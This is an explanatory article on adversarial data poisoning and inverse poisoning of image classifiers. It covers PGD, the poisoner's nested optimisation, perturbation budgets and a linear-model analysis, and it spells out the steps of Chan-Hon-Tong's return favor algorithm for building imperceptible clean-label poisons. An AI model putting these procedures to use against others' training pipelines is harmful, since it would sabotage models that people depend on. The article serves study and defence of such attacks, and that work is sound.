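# Adversarial poisoning and inverse poisoning: steering a trained model with small changes to many training samples

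## What adversarial poisoning and inverse poisoning are

Adversarial poisoning changes many of a machine-learning model's training samples so that the trained model performs badly on ordinary, unchanged samples. Each change is too small for a person to notice, and every label stays correct. The changes are made with the methods used for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies them. Random noise of the same size would do little harm. Inverse poisoning uses the same procedure to make the trained model perform better. Chan-Hon-Tong (2018), in *An Algorithm for Generating Invisible Data Poisoning Using Adversarial Noise*, tried both on the same data. Nearly all the evidence on either concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "frog" or "truck".

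### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ. Given an image x, it returns a score for each class. A loss function L compares those scores with the true label y and returns a number that is near zero when the classifier puts almost all its confidence on the true class and grows as that confidence falls. Training searches for weights that make the total loss on the training images small.

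The search proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights: it gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each training step moves every weight slightly the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, and a training run takes thousands of steps. The model's clean test accuracy is the share of held-out, unaltered images it classifies correctly after training. Adversarial poisoning is meant to lower this accuracy, and inverse poisoning is meant to raise it.

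Most experiments use one of three public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and many experiments use only 100 of those classes to save computing time. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on full ImageNet. A standard network trained on clean CIFAR-10 reaches about 95%.

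### Tampering before training and after it

Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, so the damage is already in the weights when the model goes into use. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to get a wrong answer from a trained model, without changing its weights. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses two facts about such examples. Almost any input has a perturbation (the change added to the sample, written δ) that is too faint to see but flips the model's output. A perturbation computed on one model also often works on a separately trained one. Researchers call this transfer, and poisoners depend on it because they rarely know which model will be trained on their data.

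The calculation that finds these perturbations is a by-product of training. Networks are trained with gradients from backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back one layer at a time. At each layer, it computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's weights and its inputs. It uses the input derivatives to continue to the previous layer. The first layer's inputs are the image's pixels, so the same backward pass can also supply the gradient for the image. Chan-Hon-Tong points out that getting this gradient in the programming library PyTorch only requires an instruction to keep it.

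A one-layer case shows how closely the two gradients are related. Let the score be $s = w \cdot x$, the weights multiplied by the pixels and summed, and let the loss be some function $\ell(s)$. Then

$$\nabla_w \ell = \ell'(s)\,x, \qquad \nabla_x \ell = \ell'(s)\,w.$$

Training moves the weights along the direction of the image. An attack moves the image along the direction of the weights.

The usual method for turning the image gradient into a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied in detail in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD needs a budget ε, the maximum size of the perturbation under a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

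1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the image through the model, compute the loss, and run backward to get the gradient with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed small step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, clip it back to ε. This is the projection. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that began at 100 can never leave the range 92 to 108.
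5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping and α now for the pixel step,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\right)\right).$$

The plus sign raises the loss, as an ordinary adversarial example requires, but some poisoning methods use a minus sign to lower it. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better.

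Adversarial training is a defence, and it differs from training on poisoned data in when the perturbations are computed. It recomputes them throughout training against the model's current weights, so that the model learns to classify correctly everywhere within the perturbation budget around each image. In a poisoned dataset, the perturbations are fixed before training begins, so training pushes the model to fit only those exact perturbed images, as Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*.

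### The poisoner's problem

PGD is easy to run because the model's weights are fixed. A poisoner has a harder problem because the model he wants to spoil has not been trained yet, and its weights will depend on the perturbations he chooses. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe this as a game with a fixed order of play. Nature supplies a clean dataset, the attacker perturbs some or all of the inputs within the budget, and the other player trains a model on the result and suffers from its errors on clean data.

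Written out, this gives two optimizations, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[L(f(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

The second line, the inner problem, is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the weights with the lowest loss on the perturbed images $x_i+\delta_i$ and their true labels $y_i$. The first line is the outer problem, in which the poisoner chooses, from all perturbations within the budget, those for which the resulting weights have the highest average loss on clean data drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Chan-Hon-Tong states the aim directly as minimizing test accuracy. Most others use the loss because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, so accuracy provides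 no gradient to follow.

For simple models the inner problem can be solved exactly, and early poisoning work relied on that. For deep networks this is impractical because training takes so many updates. To improve the perturbations by one gradient step, the poisoner must know how the clean loss responds to each pixel of each training image. That influence passes through every weight update, so the poisoner would have to unroll the whole training run and backpropagate through it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, which gives the poisoner about 154 million numbers to choose. Training for 100 passes over the data in batches of 128 takes about 39,000 updates. Each gradient step changes the perturbations, so training has to start again before the next one. The poisoner also usually doesn't know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training schedule, so even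 an exact solution would be for a different model from the one the victim trains.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) identifies this nested problem as the main technical difficulty in devising a poisoning attack, and replaces the full inner training with a few descent steps. According to Fowl and colleagues, that shortcut is ineffective against deep networks. Every practical method therefore solves an easier problem, on the assumption that the solution will also work for the original one. Many methods compute the perturbations on a crafting model, a network the poisoner trains, and rely on them transferring to the victim model, which someone else later trains on the perturbed data.

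Inverse poisoning replaces the outer "max" with "min", so that the weights that best fit the perturbed images also have the lowest possible loss on clean data. The inner problem is unchanged, and in both cases the person training the model follows a normal procedure. The two methods differ in their effect on the clean-data loss, which is easy to confuse with the loss on the perturbed samples. For example, *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) lowers the loss on the perturbed samples to make the data useless for training, which is poisoning.

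### A few samples changed freely, or many changed slightly

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) described an earlier form of poisoning, aimed at a classifier whose training has an exact solution. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov copied a point from one class, gave it the other class's label, and used gradient ascent to move it to where it did the most harm. They then added it to the training set without changing the existing data. They reasoned that an attacker can seldom alter an existing database but can often contribute to one, for instance by submitting samples to a malware repository.

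Work in that tradition lets the attacker change a small share of the training set in any way, including the labels. In adversarial poisoning, the attacker can change many samples, but only slightly. The labels stay correct, so the attack is called "clean-label". Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, contrast the earlier aim of changing as few samples as possible with their aim of making the changes as small as possible.

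Chan-Hon-Tong's case for the second kind is that an expert checking the dataset before training would not notice it. A frog labelled "truck" stands out, and so does a picture with a large deformation, but a frog labelled "frog" whose pixel values are each off by a few units in 255 looks like any other frog. Closer inspection doesn't help, because the label is correct. Tao and colleagues add that even if experts relabelled the whole set from scratch, the perturbed images would be just as harmful. Discarding the altered images, if a program could identify them, would waste correctly labelled data, and would leave nothing to train on if the poisoner had perturbed every image. This argument applies only to human reviewers, and software may well detect the changes. To keep the changes too small to notice, the poisoner also needs control over a large part of the training set.

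Adversarial poisoning is an untargeted attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks by goal: untargeted attacks degrade the model in general, targeted attacks aim at particular test inputs, and backdoor attacks make the model respond to a trigger pattern while otherwise behaving normally. An attacker can pursue any of these goals with correct labels, so the clean-label property alone does not identify adversarial poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, accordingly lists clean-label poisoning under both attacks on a system's availability and attacks on its integrity.

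### Who would do it, and what they call it

The most obvious person to poison training data is a saboteur. Companies that scrape training images from the web take in whatever strangers post there, and Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organizations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. Their example is weak, though. It is a rumour that the antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab had poisoned its competitors' products, which the company denied and Tao and colleagues describe as false. To perturb most of a training set, a saboteur more or less has to supply it.

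In much of the research, the person changing the data is instead its owner. Huang and colleagues imagine someone who posts a selfie and wants it to look normal to friends but be useless to a company training a face recogniser. This person can alter only their own pictures, and only once, before uploading them. They can't control the training or see the other data. A social media company is much better placed, because it could perturb every user's images before displaying them, as Fowl and colleagues suggest. They say this would protect users' privacy and also preserve the company's advantage over competitors who scrape the site. Feng and colleagues consider a narrower case, in which an organization must release data for peer assessment but does not want the recipients to build a working model from it.

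A tester has the easiest job because he controls the whole pipeline. He can perturb all the training data, retrain, and measure how far accuracy falls. Biggio and colleagues assume that their attacker knows all the training data, which they concede is generally unrealistic, because it gives them a worst case.

Papers differ on who is the "attacker" and who is the "defender" because the motives for perturbing data differ. In Tao and colleagues' paper, the attacker perturbs the data and the defender trains on it. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the defender is an artist or a private person who perturbs the data, and the attacker is whoever scrapes it and trains on it. The optimization problem is the same in both. "Victim model" is the safer term because it means the model trained on the perturbed data, regardless of which side is called the attacker.

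The technique has at least four other names, which Liu and colleagues treat as interchangeable. *Availability attack* comes from computer security, where it means making a whole system unusable. It is the broadest of the four terms and also covers cruder methods such as flipping labels. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, prefer *generalization attack*, because the attack harms the model's performance on data it has not seen. Tao and colleagues write *delusive attack*. *Unlearnable examples*, from Huang and colleagues, reflects the data owner's point of view. Chan-Hon-Tong's own term was "invisible data poisoning", and Fowl and colleagues use "adversarial poisoning" more narrowly, for their method of computing the perturbations.

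## Setting the budget: why a small change to every sample can be enough

### What the two norms permit

A perturbation budget needs a stated norm, because the same number allows very different changes under L∞ and L2. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and training code usually divides by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1. If a poisoner moves every value up or down by the same amount c, the perturbation has an L∞ norm of c and an L2 norm of √3072 × c, or about 55.4c. On a larger image, the same change per value gives a larger L2 norm.

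| Change to every value | L∞ norm | L2 norm, CIFAR image | L2 norm, 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1/255 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| ±3/255 | 0.012 | 0.65 | 4.56 |
| ±8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

The smallest change an image file can record is 1/255. Chan-Hon-Tong kept to ±1 in his mildest attack and ±3 in his strongest. Most later work allows 8/255 under L∞. Liu and colleagues use that budget and list five other methods that do, plus two with an L2 budget of 1. Tao and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5 in their baseline CIFAR-10 tests. Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, an L2 budget of 1 allows ±4.6/255, and 0.5 allows ±2.3/255. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, 0.5 would allow only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, which rounding to whole numbers would erase.

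An L2 budget also lets the poisoner concentrate the change in one pixel. Changing a pixel from black to white has an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73, almost the same as changing all 3,072 values in the image by 8/255. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that picks one pixel position and one extreme colour for each class, and gives every training image of the class that colour at that position. After training on these images, ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, scored 15.56% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.01% after training on clean data. Under L∞, the same change can be as large as 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255.

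### Why neither norm measures visibility

The budget is supposed to keep the changes invisible, but pixel norms are a poor guide to what people see. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to gradually strengthen a change to a photograph until they could just notice it. They used three photographs and ten patterns of change, and kept the answers of the 42 of 68 participants who passed an attention check. If a norm measured visibility, people would start to notice every pattern on a given photograph at the same norm.

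Participants noticed different kinds of change at different L2 norms. On a photograph of a macaw, the median participant noticed a PGD perturbation at an L2 norm of 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, but noticed a shift of every value toward mid-grey only at 4,402. Averaged over the photograph's 268,203 values, that is about 2 steps per value for PGD and 8.5 for the grey shift. L∞ thresholds also varied. On a photograph of a cat, the median threshold was 35 for a small rectangle of changed pixels and 12 for a large one. When 288 red values changed by equal amounts, the median participant noticed at 62 if they were scattered at random and at 37 if they lay around the cat's eyes. Every Lp norm gives those two patterns the same size at the same strength, so none can account for the difference.

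Liu and colleagues justify 8/255 by saying that researchers commonly consider it imperceptible. In a survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether bird photographs had been adversarially perturbed. They spotted most of the perturbed photographs at 4/255 and more than 80% of them at 8/255. The participants had seen examples beforehand, and the photographs had 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image, so the figures don't transfer directly. Still, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which perturbs faces and paintings to stop image generators from copying them, treats 4/255 as the strict setting at which the noise is truly imperceptible. A poisoner can't rely on either budget to get past a reviewer who has been warned to look for perturbations.

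A nearly invisible change can also have a large norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight image rotation. Distances between a network's internal features may match human perception better. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a distance computed with AlexNet, an early deep network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how easily people noticed various attacks. Sen and colleagues also tested a feature distance and rejected it, but their test was stricter because it required equal thresholds, not just a good correlation. Pixel norms remain the standard largely because they are easy to enforce, since one clipping operation keeps a change within an L∞ budget.

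### The exchange rate between share and size

How much damage a budget allows depends on how the learner combines its samples. The easiest learner to work out is one that takes an average. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each input x is a list of d numbers equal to yμ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The two classes are then round clouds of points centred on +μ and −μ. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) uses this model to study adversarial examples, with a linear classifier that answers with the sign of w·x. One way to learn the weights, given in the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), is to average label times input:

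$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

Multiplying by the label flips the negative cloud onto the positive one, so every term scatters around μ. With enough samples, w is close to μ, the best possible choice.

Now let a poisoner take a fraction p of the samples and add $y_i\delta$ to each, so that the positive samples move by δ and the negative ones by −δ. Because $y_i^2 = 1$, each changed term in the average grows by exactly δ, and

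$$w \approx \mu + p\,\delta.$$

If δ points against μ, the weights shrink as pδ grows. They reach zero when p times the length of δ equals the length of μ. Beyond that they point backwards, and the classifier gets most clean inputs wrong. The condition for reversing it is

$$p\,\|\delta\| > \|\mu\|.$$

The effect of poisoning depends only on the share of samples changed multiplied by how far each one moves. A poisoner who can change only 1% of the samples has to move each one 100 times as far to get the same effect as a poisoner who can change them all. Flipping a label turns a term that averages μ into one that averages −μ, so on average it has the same effect as moving that sample by 2‖μ‖. Moving every sample by slightly more than ‖μ‖, with all labels correct, thus does as much harm as flipping slightly more than half of the labels.

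The shifts have to point in similar directions. If each sample moves a distance r in its own random direction, the moves mostly cancel, and the average moves by only about r/√n. With 50,000 samples, that is 224 times less than if they had all moved the same way, which is why random noise of the same size does so little harm. Chan-Hon-Tong makes the same point about images, writing that the perturbations "should cooperate" instead of acting separately on each sample.

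### Many weak features against one strong one

The necessary shift can be small enough to hide only if the evidence that separates the classes is spread thinly over many numbers, so the exchange rate alone doesn't explain it. Tao and colleagues analyse such a case, using a mixture in which μ is (1, η, …, η), with one strong feature of mean 1 and d weak features of a much smaller mean η. The weak features represent non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

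For any weights w, the score w·x multiplied by the true label has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The classifier is right when this product is positive, so its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\|w\|}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 40,000, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 50.4% of the time. The strong feature alone is right 84.1% of the time. All the weak features together are right 97.7% of the time, because their small contributions add up while much of their noise cancels. A good learner therefore relies mostly on the weak features, and a budget of 0.02 per feature is enough to reverse each one's correlation with the label. Tao and colleagues consider two shifts of that size, one against the label and one toward it, and both leave the strong feature unchanged.

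| Training data | Mean of each weak feature | w·μ | ‖w‖ | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 5 | 2.24 | 98.7% |
| Weak features shifted against the label | −0.01 | −3 | 2.24 | 9.0% |
| Weak features shifted toward the label | 0.03 | 13 | 6.08 | 98.4% |

The shift against the label has length 0.02 × √40,000 = 4. A typical sample lies about 200 from the centre of its class, so the shift is a fiftieth of the ordinary spread. This ratio makes the shift look somewhat harder to detect than it is, because the spread of 200 comes from noise in all 40,000 directions, and the noise along the direction of the shift has a standard deviation of only 1. Someone who compared the samples with clean data would find a displacement of four standard deviations, but without clean data they would see two ordinary round clouds with no outliers.

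Changes are harder to hide when the poisoner can alter fewer samples. To get the same weights by changing 10% of the data, the poisoner would have to move each changed sample by 40. With 1% of the data, each would have to move by 400, twice the ordinary spread. If the budget stays at 0.02 per feature, changing a small share of the samples has almost no effect. Changing a tenth of them leaves the averaging learner at 98.7% accuracy. Changing half brings the weak features' weights to zero, so the learner relies on the strong feature alone and gets 84.1%. Accuracy drops below 50% only when the poisoner changes more than 62.5% of the samples.

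In their Theorem 2, Tao and colleagues compare the two shifts for any positive η. They use the Bayes optimal classifier for each training distribution, which is the best classifier for data that really came from it. For these mixtures its weights are the class mean, so it matches the averaging learner with unlimited data. Writing R for the error rate on clean data, they prove that

$$R(\text{clean}) < R(\text{toward the label}) < R(\text{against the label}).$$

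Both shifts reduce accuracy, and pushing the weak features against the label always reduces it more. With that shift, accuracy keeps falling as the number of weak features grows, and it falls below 50% once dη² exceeds 1, which happens at 10,000 weak features here. Pushing the weak features toward the label makes the classifier rely too heavily on them, but they are still correct. Accuracy therefore falls to a minimum of 82.7% at about 1,100 weak features, where clean data would give 85.4%, and then rises again. With σ = 1, the toward-label shift lowers accuracy by at most about 3.5 percentage points.

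### The attack as a ball of datasets

Tao and colleagues also describe the poisoner's options without listing perturbations one by one. They treat the training data as a probability distribution and use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place. They set the cost of moving one labelled sample to another at

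$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \Delta(x,x') + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}[y\neq y'],$$

where Δ is any distance between inputs, such as the L∞ norm of their difference. The infinite term forbids any change of label.

The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the average distance that probability moves under the best plan. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, is the largest distance that any part of the distribution moves under the best plan. The W∞ ball of radius ε around the clean distribution $\mathcal{D}$ therefore contains the distributions that a poisoner can reach by moving no sample further than ε and changing no label. The poisoner's two nested optimizations stay the same, but a single condition, $W_\infty(\mathcal{D},\widehat{\mathcal{D}})\le\epsilon$, where $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the poisoned distribution, replaces the separate limits on the perturbations.

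Both shifts of the mixture lie in the ball of radius 0.02 under L∞. The distance is also symmetric, so if the poisoned data lie within ε of the clean data, the clean data lie within ε of the poisoned data. Tao and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that adversarial training on poisoned data limits the loss on clean data. A distribution doesn't record the order of samples, so this description can't represent an attack on a learner that takes its samples in a fixed sequence. Tao and colleagues set that case aside.

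Statisticians use related distances for other kinds of tampering, and these correspond closely to the exchange rate. A limit on total variation (TV) distance caps the share of samples that an adversary changes, however far each one moves. A limit on W∞ caps how far any sample moves, however many do. A limit on W₁ caps the average movement, which is share times size. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, note that an adversary with a W₁ budget of r can shift the mean of the data by at most r, and the averaging learner depends only on that mean. They also point out that the problem is harder for least-squares regression, which depends on squares of the inputs. If a share p of the samples each move by r/p, the average movement is r, but the average squared movement is r²/p. This grows without limit as p shrinks, so a few large changes can affect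 such a learner more than many small ones.

If a defender removes outliers, the advantage shifts from replacing a few samples to moving many samples slightly. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, let an adversary replace a fraction p of the samples with anything and also move the rest by r on average. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, their algorithm can estimate the mean with an error of roughly √p + r, apart from constants and sampling error. Replacing 1% of the samples adds about 0.1 to the error, no matter how far the replacements lie from the rest. This is far too little to reverse the classifier in the mixture above, where μ has length 2.24. The small movements add r to the error. When the adversary makes only small movements, Nietert and colleagues observe that the corrupted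 data are already the best estimate in the worst case, so no filter can improve the guarantee.

Their result is about recovering a distribution from corrupted samples alone. A defender who also has some clean data, or who changes how the model trains, has more options. But the result explains why a poisoner who controls the whole dataset would choose tiny changes even if nobody looked at the images.

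### What carries over to deep networks

A pixel change of ±8/255 is small compared with the visible differences between photographs of frogs and trucks. The attack works on a deep network because a change that is small in pixels can be large in the features that the network computes from them.

Part of this sensitivity comes from adding up many small effects. Suppose a single unit multiplies d inputs by weights of +1/√d or −1/√d and sums the results, which keeps the output around 1 for random inputs of size 1. If a poisoner moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by ε√d, which is 1.74 for a CIFAR image and ε = 8/255. Choosing the signs at random would change the output by only about 0.03, because most of the contributions would cancel.

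In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. For a small ε, an L∞ budget can change the loss by at most about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, this sum grows as √d in many standard architectures, where d is the input dimension, so by that measure larger images are easier to perturb.

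The other part comes from stacking layers. Chan-Hon-Tong describes it with a Lipschitz constant, a number Ω such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than Ω times that distance:

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \le \Omega\,\|\delta\|.$$

For a simple network of alternating linear layers and ReLUs (which replace negative numbers with zero), Ω is at most the product of the maximum factors by which each linear layer can stretch its input. Ten layers that can each double a distance could together multiply it by 1,024. Chan-Hon-Tong quotes a norm of about 5.9 billion for AlexNet. Such figures are upper bounds, and the actual stretching can be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

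Attacks on trained networks give better evidence. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* reports tests of ordinary networks against a standard collection of four attacks. A ResNet-18 with 91.67% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to 39.15% when the attacks could change each value by up to 1/255, and to 0.04% at 4/255. A larger network, trained to tell 200 kinds of birds apart in 224 by 224 photographs, fell from 73.72% to 0.15% at 1/255. Larger images should be more vulnerable, but the bird task is also harder, which may explain some of the difference.

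Sensitivity lets a poisoner apply the linear argument to features instead of pixels. The last layer of a classifier is linear, and its inputs are the features from the layers below. An invisible change to an image may move these features by more than the distance between class centres. The condition p‖δ‖ > ‖μ‖ then applies in feature space, where δ can be much larger relative to μ. Chan-Hon-Tong's experiments are close to this case, since he froze the lower layers and trained only a linear classifier on top. The assumption of round clouds is also less artificial in feature space. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) defends a Gaussian model of features on the grounds that the normalization steps in modern networks often leave them spread about equally in all directions.

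This argument is weaker when the victim trains the whole network, because the features then change as it learns. Low sensitivity would still be a problem for the poisoner, and adversarial training resists these attacks partly by reducing sensitivity. Ordinary training on poisoned images seems to increase it. Liu and colleagues examined the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to the input pixels, and found that training on their perturbed images generally made the network more sensitive, in more directions.

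### What does not carry over

The mixture badly underestimates the effect of strengthening features that already agree with the label, predicting that it should barely matter. Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Clean training gave 94.62% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 61.35% when they perturbed each image to look more like its own class to a trained network, and to 15.70% when they perturbed each image toward a wrong class, which matches the order in Theorem 2. But when they added one shared pattern to all images of a class, also chosen to strengthen the correct answer, accuracy fell further, to 13.58%.

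An average can't fail in this way, because it weights every feature in proportion to its mean. In the mixture, the strong feature keeps its weight of 1 whatever happens to the weak ones. A network trained by gradient descent, however, learns a feature only while doing so lowers the loss. If an added pattern lets the network classify the training images almost perfectly, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so further training does little to teach the network what a frog looks like. Tao and colleagues attribute the effect to a known tendency of such networks to learn a few simple features and ignore other useful ones.

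The exchange rate fails as well. In an average, every poisoned sample cancels part of what the clean samples contribute. Liu and colleagues worked out what happens in a network when a fraction p of the training images carries their perturbations. Let $L_c$ be the loss on the clean images, $L_u$ the loss on the perturbed ones and α the learning rate. For a small training step, the clean loss changes by about

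$$-\alpha\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\,p\,\nabla L_u + (1-p)\,\nabla L_c\,\big].$$

For the perturbed images to undo what the network learns from the clean ones, the two gradients would have to point in opposing directions, so that $\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u$ is negative. Liu and colleagues measured them during training and found them nearly perpendicular. The product is then about zero, and the change reduces to

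$$-\alpha\,(1-p)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2.$$

The clean loss still falls at every step, only more slowly. The network learns about as much as it would from the clean images alone, which is why accuracy in their tests collapsed only after they had perturbed more than 80% of the training set. They showed this for their own perturbations at a budget of 8/255. If the gradients stay perpendicular at larger budgets, a poisoner who controls half of the data can't make up for the other half by doubling the size of each change.

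## Steering toward chosen weights: the return favor algorithm

Small changes to many images add up only if they push the classifier in a common direction, so the poisoner needs a way to choose that direction. In Chan-Hon-Tong's return favor algorithm, the poisoner picks target weights, θ_poison, that would make the classifier do badly on the test set, then perturbs the training images so that ordinary training ends up near those weights.

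Fixing a target simplifies the poisoner's nested problem in two stages. Let A stand for the victim's training procedure, which takes a dataset and returns weights. Chan-Hon-Tong first replaces test accuracy, which gives no gradient to follow, with a distance between two sets of weights:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\theta_{\text{poison}} - A(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_N+\delta_N,\;y_1,\dots,y_N)\big\|.$$

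A still includes the whole training run, so he removes that too. The algorithm changes each image separately to raise the score that the target weights give to its true label, on the assumption that training on such images will lead to the target weights. He calls this assumption "far from trivial" and supports it only with experiments.

### A frozen network with a linear classifier on top

The victim model in those experiments uses the first layers of VGG, an image network trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into a list of features. The weights of these layers stay fixed. The victim trains only the upper part of the model, a linear support vector machine (SVM), on those features.

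An SVM is a linear classifier that tries to put every training point on the correct side of a boundary with some margin to spare. For two classes, with labels of +1 and −1 and with $z_i = G(x_i)$ for the features of image i, it solves

$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 + C\sum_i \ell\big(y_i\,\theta\cdot z_i\big),$$

where ℓ is zero once the score $y_i\,\theta\cdot z_i$ reaches 1 and grows as the score falls below that. The constant C sets how much errors count against the length of the weights. Chan-Hon-Tong used the software package LIBLINEAR with its default of C = 1. For more than two classes, LIBLINEAR by default trains one such classifier per class, each separating that class from all the others.

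This problem is convex and has a single best solution, so repeated runs give the same weights. That makes "reaching the target weights" a well-defined goal. Two deep networks trained from scratch on the same data usually end up with quite different weights. However, this setup gives a weaker classifier, because VGG had learned its features from a different dataset. With clean data, the pipeline scored 75% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on CIFAR-100.

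### The steps

1. Obtain target weights. Chan-Hon-Tong trained the same kind of SVM on the test images and reversed the sign of the resulting weights.
2. Attach the target weights to the frozen layers as a last layer. He calls the result the auxiliary network.
3. Run each training image through the auxiliary network, compute the cross-entropy loss on its true label (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label), and run backward to get the gradient for each pixel value.
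4. Move the image so that this loss falls. If the pixels are integers, change each value by 1, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the data are real numbers, take a step of L2 length 1 along the gradient.
5. Keep the original labels and release the images. The victim then trains an SVM on them in the normal way.

For integer pixels, step 4 is

$$x' = x - \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x;\theta_{\text{poison}}),y)\big).$$

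The published pseudo-code adds the gradient to the pixels in this step. Its training routine subtracts the gradient that the same function returns for the weights, so the function must return gradients of the loss. Adding such a gradient to the pixels would lower the image's score under the target weights, but Chan-Hon-Tong's explanation calls for a higher score. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, also describe his method as minimizing the loss under fixed target weights. Because the target is the reverse of a good classifier, a step in the wrong direction would strengthen the good classifier. Anyone implementing the algorithm can check the sign by measuring the auxiliary network's loss before and after the step.

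The rule for real-valued data is also ambiguous unless the scale of the data is stated. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of L2 length 1 equals the L2 budget that some later methods use. If they run from 0 to 255, the same step changes the values of a CIFAR image by less than 0.02 on average.

One pass of the algorithm runs the model forward and backward once per image, which is about as much computation as one training epoch. The poisoner can repeat steps 3 and 4 on the images he has already changed, and each repetition increases the largest change in any pixel value by at most 1.

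### Why training should return the favor

The name refers to an exchange. The poisoner makes the training images score well under the target weights, and training then favours weights under which the images score well. For an SVM, the exchange follows partly from the form of the solution. The best weights are always a weighted sum of the training points,

$$\theta = \sum_i a_i\,y_i\,z_i,$$

where each $a_i$ is zero or positive, and is zero for points that lie beyond the margin. Suppose the poisoner could move the features directly, adding $\tau y_i\theta_{\text{poison}}$ to each point for some small τ. The new solution would be

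$$\theta' = \sum_i a'_i\,y_i\,z_i + \tau\Big(\sum_i a'_i\Big)\theta_{\text{poison}}.$$

Training on the moved points thus adds a multiple of the target weights to the solution. But the other term still contains the original class differences, which pull the solution toward the good weights. The coefficients $a'_i$ also change, because moving the points changes which of them lie near the boundary. The formula therefore gives a direction but doesn't determine how far the weights will move.

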